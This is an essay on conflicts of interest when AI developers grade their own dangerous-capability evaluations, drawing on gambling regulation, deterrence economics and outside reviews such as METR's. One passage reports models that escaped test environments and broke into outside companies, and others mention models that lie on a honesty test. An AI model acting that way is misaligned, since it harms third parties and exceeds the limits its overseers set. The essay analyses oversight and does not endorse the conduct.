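# When AI developers grade their own safety results: lessons from gambling regulation

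## What is a conflicted resolver, and when is an AI developer one?

AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, test their models for dangerous abilities before selling them. In most cases the same company chooses the tests, runs them, decides whether the model passed, publishes the outcome and earns money once the model is released. Gambling regulators are familiar with this kind of arrangement, because the people who run a game, measure it or pay out on it often profit from its result. Their safeguards include outside testing of games, limits on who may bet, and units that investigate suspicious bets.

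A casino in the US state of Missouri, for example, reports how much its own slot machines pay back. The Missouri Gaming Commission's rule *Payout Percentage for Electronic Gaming Devices* requires the casino to display, by the tenth of each month, the share of all stakes that its machines returned to players the month before. The casino displays the figure at the entrance to the gaming floor and on the main cashier's cage. It also sends details to the regulator by the 15th. The regulator reviews them and posts them by the tenth of the following month, according to the commission's *Slot Payout Percentages by Location*. January's rate is therefore on display in the casino for about a month before the reviewed figures appear.

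The AI counterpart is a document such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model the company announced on September 1, 2026. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

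Both reports may be accurate, but each company stands to gain from a particular result. Gamblers prefer machines that pay back more, and a developer can sell a model more freely if it finds the model less dangerous.

### Resolver, stake and conflict

A resolver is whoever officially decides how an uncertain question came out, such as which team won, what share of the money wagered a gambling machine paid out, or whether a model passed a safety test. The word comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events and a contract "resolves" when somebody declares the answer. A conflicted resolver is one with a stake in the answer, meaning something it gains or loses depending on what the answer is. Money is the obvious example, but a promotion or a launch date also counts. A stake creates a conflict of interest because the resolver has a duty to answer correctly but may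 want an answer other than the correct one.

An AI developer has a financial stake in releasing its models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the next version, lists a price of $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $40 per million tokens of output. Anthropic earns none of that on a model it doesn't release.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this a "structural conflict of interest". A developer must decide when its models are too risky to release while also trying to make them more capable, move fast and keep its place in the market. They write that this pressure can reach safety staff, who may have to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a deadline. Some of these authors work for organisations that could take on the auditing they recommend, so they have a stake in that remedy,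 but their account of developers' incentives holds up even if one rejects it.

### Seven functions behind a certified result

Any certified result depends on seven roles: framing the question (which includes choosing the test and the pass mark), producing the event, measuring what happened, judging the measurement against a threshold, settling whatever depends on the verdict, publishing the verdict, and profiting from the result. Rules on separation of functions give these roles to different, independent people. The table shows how the roles are usually divided for four kinds of result. In the AI column, settling means deciding whether to release the model and with what precautions.

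| Function | Football bet | Slot machine's payout rate | Prediction-market contract | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Bookmaker words the bet; the sport writes the rules of play | Game designer sets the intended rate; regulator sets the standard | Exchange words the contract | Developer writes the threshold and picks the tests |
| Producing the event | The two teams | Operator's machine | Usually outsiders, such as voters or courts | Developer's model, in a test the developer sets up |
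| Measuring it | Referee and match officials | Operator, from its records of stakes and wins | Usually a public source, such as an election authority | Mostly the developer, with some outside testers |
| Judging it against a threshold | Match officials and the league | Operator, within the regulator's limits | Exchange staff, or on some platforms a vote | Developer |
| Settling | Bookmaker | Operator | Exchange or its software | Developer |
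| Publishing | League | Operator; in Missouri the regulator too | Exchange | Developer |
| Profiting | Bookmaker or winning bettors | Operator | Winning traders; exchange, from fees | Developer |

A bookmaker writes the terms of a football bet, pays it out and profits from it. It can lose heavily on a last-minute goal, but it normally has no say in whether the goal counts, because the sport's officials certify the result. The bookmaker therefore has a stake in the result but is not the resolver, which makes ordinary sports betting only a loose comparison for AI safety testing.

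Casinos are closer, because a casino's own machines produce the results, it measures them from its own records, and it keeps what the players lose. A lottery company that draws its own numbers is in much the same position. So are some prediction markets, including those where holders of a digital token vote on the answer and may have a financial stake in it.

A slot machine's payout rate can at least be checked with arithmetic. Britain's Gambling Commission requires online operators to monitor their own games, on top of checks by outside laboratories, and its *Live return to player performance monitoring of games of chance* works through an example. Players staked £1,200,000 in a month on a game designed to return 91.68% of stakes. They won £1,085,000, a return of 90.42%, which is 1.26 percentage points below the design. Whether that gap indicates a fault depends on the number of plays and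 on the game's volatility, meaning how widely single results scatter around the average. With this game's standard deviation of 5.6, the allowed gap in percentage points at 95% confidence is 100 × 1.96 × 5.6 ÷ √n, where n is the number of plays. The allowance is about 1.74 points either way after 400,000 plays, so the game passes, but it shrinks to 1.10 points after a million plays, and the same return fails.

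The Gambling Commission lets the operator choose how often to measure, over how many plays, and at what confidence level, up to 99%. At 99%, the million-play game would pass again. So the operator, which does both the framing and the measuring, still has some discretion. But anyone with the records and the formula can redo the calculation and see which choices the operator made.

### How one model reached the market

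Claude Mythos 5.1 went through a sequence typical of the large developers. It begins with a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which test results trigger which precautions. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known kinds of weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches "CB-2" if it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need for a new kind of weapon. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the campaign group The Midas Project, objects to this first step because the companies write the standards for their own grades.

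Safety evaluations test whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic assembled expert panels, a planning exercise for teams of biologists and five automated tests. Outside firms helped build several of them. Anthropic set the scores that would count as notable, such as above 0.80 on two long virology tasks and at least 0.221, the human experts' average, on virology questions with images. It also decides which tests to retire. It plans to drop one on evading the safety screening of DNA orders because it doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work biologically.

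To run such tests well, a developer has to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. A model that refuses a dangerous question can score as badly as one that doesn't know the answer, so Anthropic did much of this testing on an earlier version without the usual safeguards. A developer that put less effort into elicitation would get lower scores and make its model look safer without falsifying anything.

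Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the virology tasks and 0.58 on the questions with images, all above the marks. On the DNA test, it met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. Experts also rated the model's help from 0 (no better than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. One of three chemists gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4.

No formula turns those numbers into a verdict. Anthropic found it hard to be sure about CB-1 and treated the model as having reached it. It decided, with "some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. In a separate test on running influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic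 classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have hit its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. Those are reasonable grounds for distrusting a test, but they also let a company with a stake in the answer set aside an unwelcome score, and readers of the card have little information for judging how much weight they deserve.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the successor model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) described the method as gathering a lot of data and then going by feel. Mowshowitz thought this usually leads to good decisions and agreed that the newer model had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher number would have changed the verdict. The slot operator can state its own threshold to two decimal places.

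After the verdicts, Anthropic released the model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, blocks certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, is the same model with some of those blocks removed.

Anthropic reported all of this in a system card, which some developers call a model card or model report. It is the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results at release. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the chemical and biological sections of several such reports. All of them were weak on examples of the test material and on detailed elicitation conditions, which an outsider would need to repeat the work. The developer also chooses what to include, and *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that selective reporting can make even a technically rigorous evaluation misleading.

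Outsiders help test AI models, but the developer still judges the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was among the outsiders that took part in testing Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic treats their findings as a contribution to its own decisions. OpenAI takes a similar view in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which says outside evaluations supply "additional evidence" for claims about a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that outside evaluators also need access to the model and the developer's permission to assess it.

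A developer would stop being a conflicted resolver if somebody else gave the binding verdict, or if the answer made no difference to what it could sell. In the first case, it would be like the bookmaker, who has a stake in the result but doesn't decide it. Whether the second condition holds varies from question to question. Anthropic already had protections in place for models at the CB-1 level, so treating Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model probably added little burden. A developer has more at stake when a "yes" would bring new restrictions or a delay.

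### Conflict, error and misconduct

A conflict of interest comes from somebody's position, so they can have one without committing misconduct, such as hiding a bad score or dropping a test because the model failed it. A referee whose brother plays for one of the teams has a conflict before kick-off and may still referee perfectly.

Wrong figures can also come from a simple mistake or an odd method of counting. Connecticut publishes payout figures for its two tribal casinos. According to a footnote in *Selected Video Facsimile/Slot Machine Data from Foxwoods and Mohegan Sun Casinos*, Mohegan Sun may have overstated its payout percentage. The casino counted promotional credits in the total that players staked but left them out of its own winnings. Suppose players stake $100, of which $5 is promotional credit, and the machines pay back $90. The true payout is 90%, but this method counts only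 $5 as the casino's winnings, which gives a payout of 95%. The footnote contains no accusation of cheating, though the error runs in the direction that suits a casino.

AI developers make ordinary mistakes too. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

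Conflicted resolvers don't always give the convenient answer. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". Both ratings suggest that developers don't simply report whatever helps sales, but they are weaker evidence than they look because neither stopped a launch. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards, decided for itself that they were good enough and released the model.

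A conflict of interest matters even where nobody has misbehaved, because an outsider who has only the system card cannot tell whether a verdict is careful or merely convenient. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) discuss two disclosures from July 2026 in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, a commentary supporting a US bill to license outside assessors. OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows of these failures only because the developers chose to disclose them. This slightly overstates the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face's security team had independently noticed suspicious activity. It fits the Anthropic case better because,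 by Freedman and Hadfield's account, nobody had detected those break-ins at the time.

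## When does a stake in the outcome change the reported result?

Economists usually treat rule-breaking as a choice that depends on what a person expects to gain and lose. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when it offers them more, on average, than other uses of their time and resources. The same reasoning applies to a resolver tempted to file a false report. Suppose the false report is worth G. Somebody detects it with probability p, and detection costs the resolver F in total. The expected cost is p times F, so the false report does not pay if

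pF ≥ G.

This version assumes the resolver keeps the gain even after detection. If it loses the gain too, the condition becomes p(G + F) ≥ G, and a somewhat smaller penalty is enough. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on auditing the reasons one party gives another, uses the second version and adds any difference in cost between preparing an honest report and a misleading one.

The inequality also assumes risk neutrality, meaning that a 20% chance of losing $100 matters as much as a certain loss of $20. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that people who dislike risk are easier to deter, and add that no fine can exceed what the offender owns. Becker thought many offenders like risk, because they seemed to respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a proportionally harsher punishment. The resolver must also have a rough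 idea of p and F. Under these conditions, the inequality applies to a casino, a developer or a voter who holds a position in the bet being decided.

### A worked example

The figures are illustrative, apart from the revenue and the daily fine. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Suppose 5% of that, or $850 million a quarter, depends on a new model, and an honest report of a dangerous result would delay the model by 30 days. The quarter has 92 days, so the delay costs $850 million × 30 ÷ 92, or about $277 million. If outsiders would detect one false report in five, F must be at least $277 million ÷ 0.2, or about $1.4 billion.

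The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office lists a maximum fine of $1 million a day for most violations, which comes to $365 million over a year. If the fine were the only cost, it would deter the false report only if the chance of detection were at least 76%.

Revenue overstates the gain, since a developer saves some costs while a model is off the market. At p = 0.2, a $365 million fine cancels out a gain of $73 million, so the fine would be enough if the developer kept less than about 26 cents of each dollar of delayed revenue as profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin that quarter was 15%, which suggests that the fine might work. But the company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and delaying one model by a month wouldn't let it cancel those bills. A delay could also send customers to a competitor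 permanently. The true gain could therefore be above or below $73 million.

The fine is also only part of F. Suppose exposure would cost the developer $500 million in lost customers, $400 million in lawsuits and $300 million in replacing staff who resign. F rises to about $1.57 billion, and the expected cost, p times F, rises to $313 million. That is more than the $277 million gain, so the false report is no longer profitable. If the chance of detection is 10% instead of 20%, the expected cost drops to $157 million and the false report is profitable again.

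Those extra costs are guesses, but each has some basis. The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that a company selling shares is legally liable for what its prospectus says about risk. It also describes an employee who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety and then resigned. A developer that recruits people through such a reputation has more to lose when they stop believing in it.

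Heavy penalties achieve little if detection is rare. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. The regulator could strip auditors of their certification for inaccurate reports, but it barely looked at the reports. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of these audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Some audits cost less than the measurements would have, so the auditors presumably skipped some of them.

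The researchers then changed the arrangement for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had an independent agency repeat 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. False passes fell by 80%, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the changes were combined, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the repeat readings alone. The same auditors reported more truthfully at factories in the new system than at those in the old one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from using different auditors.

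### Results can shift without a lie

Weak elicitation is one of several ways a developer can get a convenient result without writing anything false. An outsider who suspects it will struggle to prove it, so the chance of being caught, p, falls towards zero, and no realistic penalty is large enough to compensate.

People also find it easier to distort a result than to invent one. *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information*, a 2021 review, reports that people tend to avoid lying even when they are unlikely to be caught, but lie more when they can justify it to themselves. In *Justified ethicality* (2011), Shalvi, Dana and colleagues paid people according to the die roll they reported. Some people rolled three times. Only their first roll counted, but the results suggested that they reported the highest of the three. A single roll is a six about 17% of the time, while the highest of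 three rolls is a six about 42% of the time. People who could see only one roll lied less.

Unclear instructions or measurements can have a similar effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ambiguous Situations Make It Easier to Justify Ethical Transgressions* describes an experiment in which people had to report the number on the die closest to a target. They were right about 90% of the time when they were paid for accuracy and about 84% of the time when they were paid for higher numbers. When paid for higher numbers, they were more likely to report the next-closest die if it showed a higher number. The participants were individuals playing for small sums. A company has reviewers who may catch such errors, though they often work for the same company and share its stake.

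An AI developer has at least five kinds of discretion over a safety result:

- It chooses which tests to run, and often whether anyone else examines the choice. One developer's safety framework provides for outside input on its test methods only "as deemed appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored it 25% on that point.
- It decides how much effort to put into elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison in which an older Claude model solved 33% of a set of software problems with low effort and 62.2% with high effort. With a danger threshold of 50%, the effort alone would have settled the verdict. Low effort can have an innocent explanation, since METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the setup for just two models in one of its own studies.
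- It interprets the threshold. OpenAI once wrote that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, which leaves open how close a model can come before it counts as dangerous. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 critique, complained that developers usually don't explain why such strong results still indicate safety.
- It decides when to stop. A team may accept a reassuring score at once but spend a week looking for faults in the test after an alarming one. Each fault it finds may be real, yet the reassuring tests never get the same scrutiny.
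- It decides what to leave out. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, by the research group FAR.AI, OpenAI published results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. For the model behind its Deep Research product, it at first gave only a "medium" risk rating and promised the details later. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 commentary, noticed gaps in Anthropic's first risk report and proposed a section headed "Risks Not Considered".

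Retesting until a good result appears, and then reporting only that result, combines the last two. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a 20% chance of passing any single run by luck. The chance that it fails all five of five independent runs is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it has a 67% chance of passing at least once. With ten runs the chance is 89%, even if every run is conducted honestly and the published score is genuine.

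Repeated runs on one model are rarely fully independent, because they share the same questions and the same weaknesses, and this lowers the overall chance of a lucky pass. Readers can correct for the repeated runs only if they know about all five, not just the best one. To hold the overall chance of a lucky pass at 20%, they would set a pass mark that a single run would meet by luck only 4.4% of the time.

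Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users choose between answers from two unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. To measure what luck alone could add, the researchers entered one model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, a gap within the margin of error but wide enough for four other models to rank between the two entries. The researchers could not see Meta's private scores, so they could not say how much Meta had gained. Several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the ranking.

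### Which way the stake pulls

On Chatbot Arena, Meta stood to gain by making its models look more capable. In a safety evaluation, a developer more often gains from a low score. A developer can have both incentives for the same skill. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws in software attracts security firms as customers, but it may also cross a threshold for dangerous hacking ability. The developer could then try harder to elicit the model's best performance on the tests in its launch announcement than on those in its system card. Outsiders can look for this by comparing scores on similar tasks in the two documents.

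A developer may even gain by overstating risk. The State of AI argues that warnings about dangerous AI have helped Anthropic commercially by setting it apart as the careful company. Strict rules could also cost smaller rivals more than they cost a large developer. Such motives are hard to tell from sincere worry because both produce the same warnings.

Developers have reported other unwelcome results besides OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began saying that their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Their case for safety therefore depends on how well their safeguards work, which is another result they have a stake in.

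A casino obviously gains from publishing a high payout rate, so a sceptical gambler knows to suspect that the figure is too high. A reader of a system card first has to work out, for each result, which answer would have suited the developer.

### When reputation is enough

The usual reply is that a company hoping to sell AI models for decades would be foolish to risk its reputation for one early release. In the inequality, reputational damage adds to F and may be far larger than any fine.

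Good evidence for this comes from finance. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied penalties that British regulators announced between 2001 and 2011. The regulators revealed the offence and the fine together, which made the market's reaction easier to measure. On average, the penalised companies' reputational losses were nearly nine times the fine. If a developer were fined $365 million and also lost nine times that amount through reputational damage, F would be $3.65 billion. Even with a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost would be $730 million, far above the $277 million gain.

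However, the losses appeared only when the misconduct had hurt the company's own customers or investors. Share prices did not react when it had hurt outsiders, so the expected cost in the example falls back to $73 million in those cases. The multiple of nine is also a poor guide to any single case, because the losses did not depend on the size of the fine and were smaller for larger companies. In a column for VoxEU, the same three economists concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders.

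Most of the people a biological weapon might kill are outsiders to the developer whose model helped make it. The developer's concern for its reputation protects them only if an error in its report later comes to light and people trace it back to the report. If an error has a 50% chance of coming to light and then a 20% chance of being traced, the chance of both, p, is only 0.1.

A developer that exaggerates how well its model writes code is likely to be found out and blamed, because customers notice within days. Both are much less likely when it understates the risk that its model could help someone build a weapon, since nobody may ever try. If somebody does, investigators have to establish which model helped, and then whether the developer's tests should have revealed the danger or it made an honest mistake.

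The problem is worse when disasters are rare. Suppose a developer reports a 0.1% yearly chance that its model contributes to a catastrophe, when the true chance is 1%. It still has a 99% chance of avoiding one that year, compared with 99.9% if the report had been right. Such a year therefore provides almost no evidence about which figure was correct, and the developer keeps its reputation unless somebody else can check the tests.

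## Do AI developers' own safety results hold up when outsiders check them?

Outsiders have checked only a small part of what developers report about safety, and critics often fail to distinguish three different faults in those reports. A number may be wrong, the developer may interpret a correct number generously, or the developer may omit something that would have changed a reader's mind. Rerunning a test can expose a wrong number, but it can't reveal a test or an incident that the developer left out.

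### A test that outsiders ran themselves

The clearest evidence on whether developers publish wrong numbers comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It ran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its results with the published scores.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) |
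|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that "systematic over-estimation is rare".

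The comparison would have missed a modest exaggeration, though. The standard error of Epoch AI's scores ranged from 2 to 3.2 points, so a published score had to be roughly 4 to 6 points off to be flagged. Six of the seven developers that had published scores reported more than Epoch AI measured, and the average excess across the seven was 1.1 points. These figures exclude Mistral, which had published no score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. If honest scores were equally likely to land above or below Epoch AI's, six or more out of seven would land above about 6% of the time. Developers could produce this pattern by running the evaluation twice and reporting the better score, but it could also be due to chance, and seven models are too few to tell.

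GPQA Diamond is also a poor guide to safety tests. Anyone with access to a model can run it, and every question has a right answer, so a developer that inflated its score could expect somebody to notice. Many tests for dangerous abilities are private, need a version of the model without safeguards, and rely on experts to judge the results. Developers also usually want a low score on these tests, whereas they want a high one on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's comparison therefore suggests that developers report accurately where outsiders can easily check, but it doesn't show whether they do so elsewhere.

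Low danger ratings, which usually suit the developer, are also harder for outsiders to confirm than high ones. Outsiders can confirm a high rating by watching the model succeed at a dangerous task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more time or better elicitation.

### Anthropic's ruling on its own threshold

Anthropic spent much of 2026 deciding whether AI was dramatically accelerating the company's research. Its safety framework includes a threshold for this because a developer whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them.

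Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version of Anthropic's threshold in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if the automation of research by AI is a plausible explanation for the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company had updated this threshold since its previous risk report, so it was grading itself against a standard it had recently changed.

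In that previous report, from February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) thought the evidence didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse, and it had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other later evidence supported that conclusion. METR (2026) judged the evidence "generally clearly represented" in another Anthropic report about the same model, which dealt with sabotage.

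In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster but hadn't yet doubled its speed. Benzinga relayed this to investors in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic's private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

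The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, but the gap between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Anthropic interpreted the result generously and disclosed its doubts only in the private version. A reader of the public version would have assumed that the company was safely below the threshold. Outsiders learned of the omission only because Anthropic had let METR see both versions.

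In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

### What METR measured, and what readers can check

METR published its own estimate on the same day, November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access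 to the unreleased models.

The main public measurement uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on it about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

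METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. A rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a rate of about 1.72. If the threshold requires AI to double the pace by itself, Anthropic was still short of it. Cotra applies the factor of two to overall progress and asks only whether AI plausibly explains the increase. On that reading, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic decides which reading applies.

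Readers can't check much of this for themselves. Under the terms set out in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check.

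Anthropic's reason for withholding details is believable, and a safety-minded outsider might share it, since publishing research shortcuts could accelerate the whole industry. But withholding them also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. METR has no sales that depend on the answer, but it relies on Anthropic for access, and readers can't tell whether that affected its judgement.

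These terms were still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

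### Five days later

In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

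The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could have reached this verdict earlier. In August, it had considered a factor above two plausible. It announced the change five days after METR published, so outside scrutiny may have prompted the change. New internal evidence or the lawyers working on the share sale could equally explain the timing.

An admission is also easier to make when it has few consequences. The Midas Project quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, on the "enormous amount of pressure" it created to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Under that version, crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development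 if it couldn't meet its safety standards. By November, an admission had milder consequences for the company than it would have had a year earlier, so the announcement is easier to believe but weaker evidence of candour.

Outsiders without private data did no better. In July, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's published figures on how much code its staff were producing to estimate that AI had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, this would not show that overall progress had doubled, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires researchers to work roughly four to nine times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, another outside researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).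 Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", though flawed, was closer to METR's eventual estimate than Greenblatt's forecast was.

### Disputes over what a result requires

Without special access, outsiders can also compare a developer's published results with its own rules. They have to rely on the developer's account of the facts, but they can still check whether the conclusion follows from those facts.

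In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that under OpenAI's safety framework this rating should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods.

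OpenAI itself assigned the rating that led to this dispute, so nobody accused it of reporting a wrong number. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was clear. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning, but it also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, and a safeguard that depends on an ability nobody can measure may never apply. No independent body could settle the argument before the model went on sale.

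xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had a threshold that was much harder to misread. Its framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing that rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Readings just inside the limit were a warning sign among the Gujarat pollution audits, but there the researchers had hundreds of factories to compare. A single score of 49% could easily be genuine.

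Some outsiders grade developers' safety practices more broadly. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using evidence collected up to June 3.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
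| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The risk assessment column includes whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, how hard it tries to elicit them and whether outsiders take part. The experts relied on published documents and survey answers from five of the companies, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. They didn't rerun any safety tests, so a C+ reflects how a company tests, not whether its results are correct. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but it left the grading to the panel.

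### What outsiders could not have known

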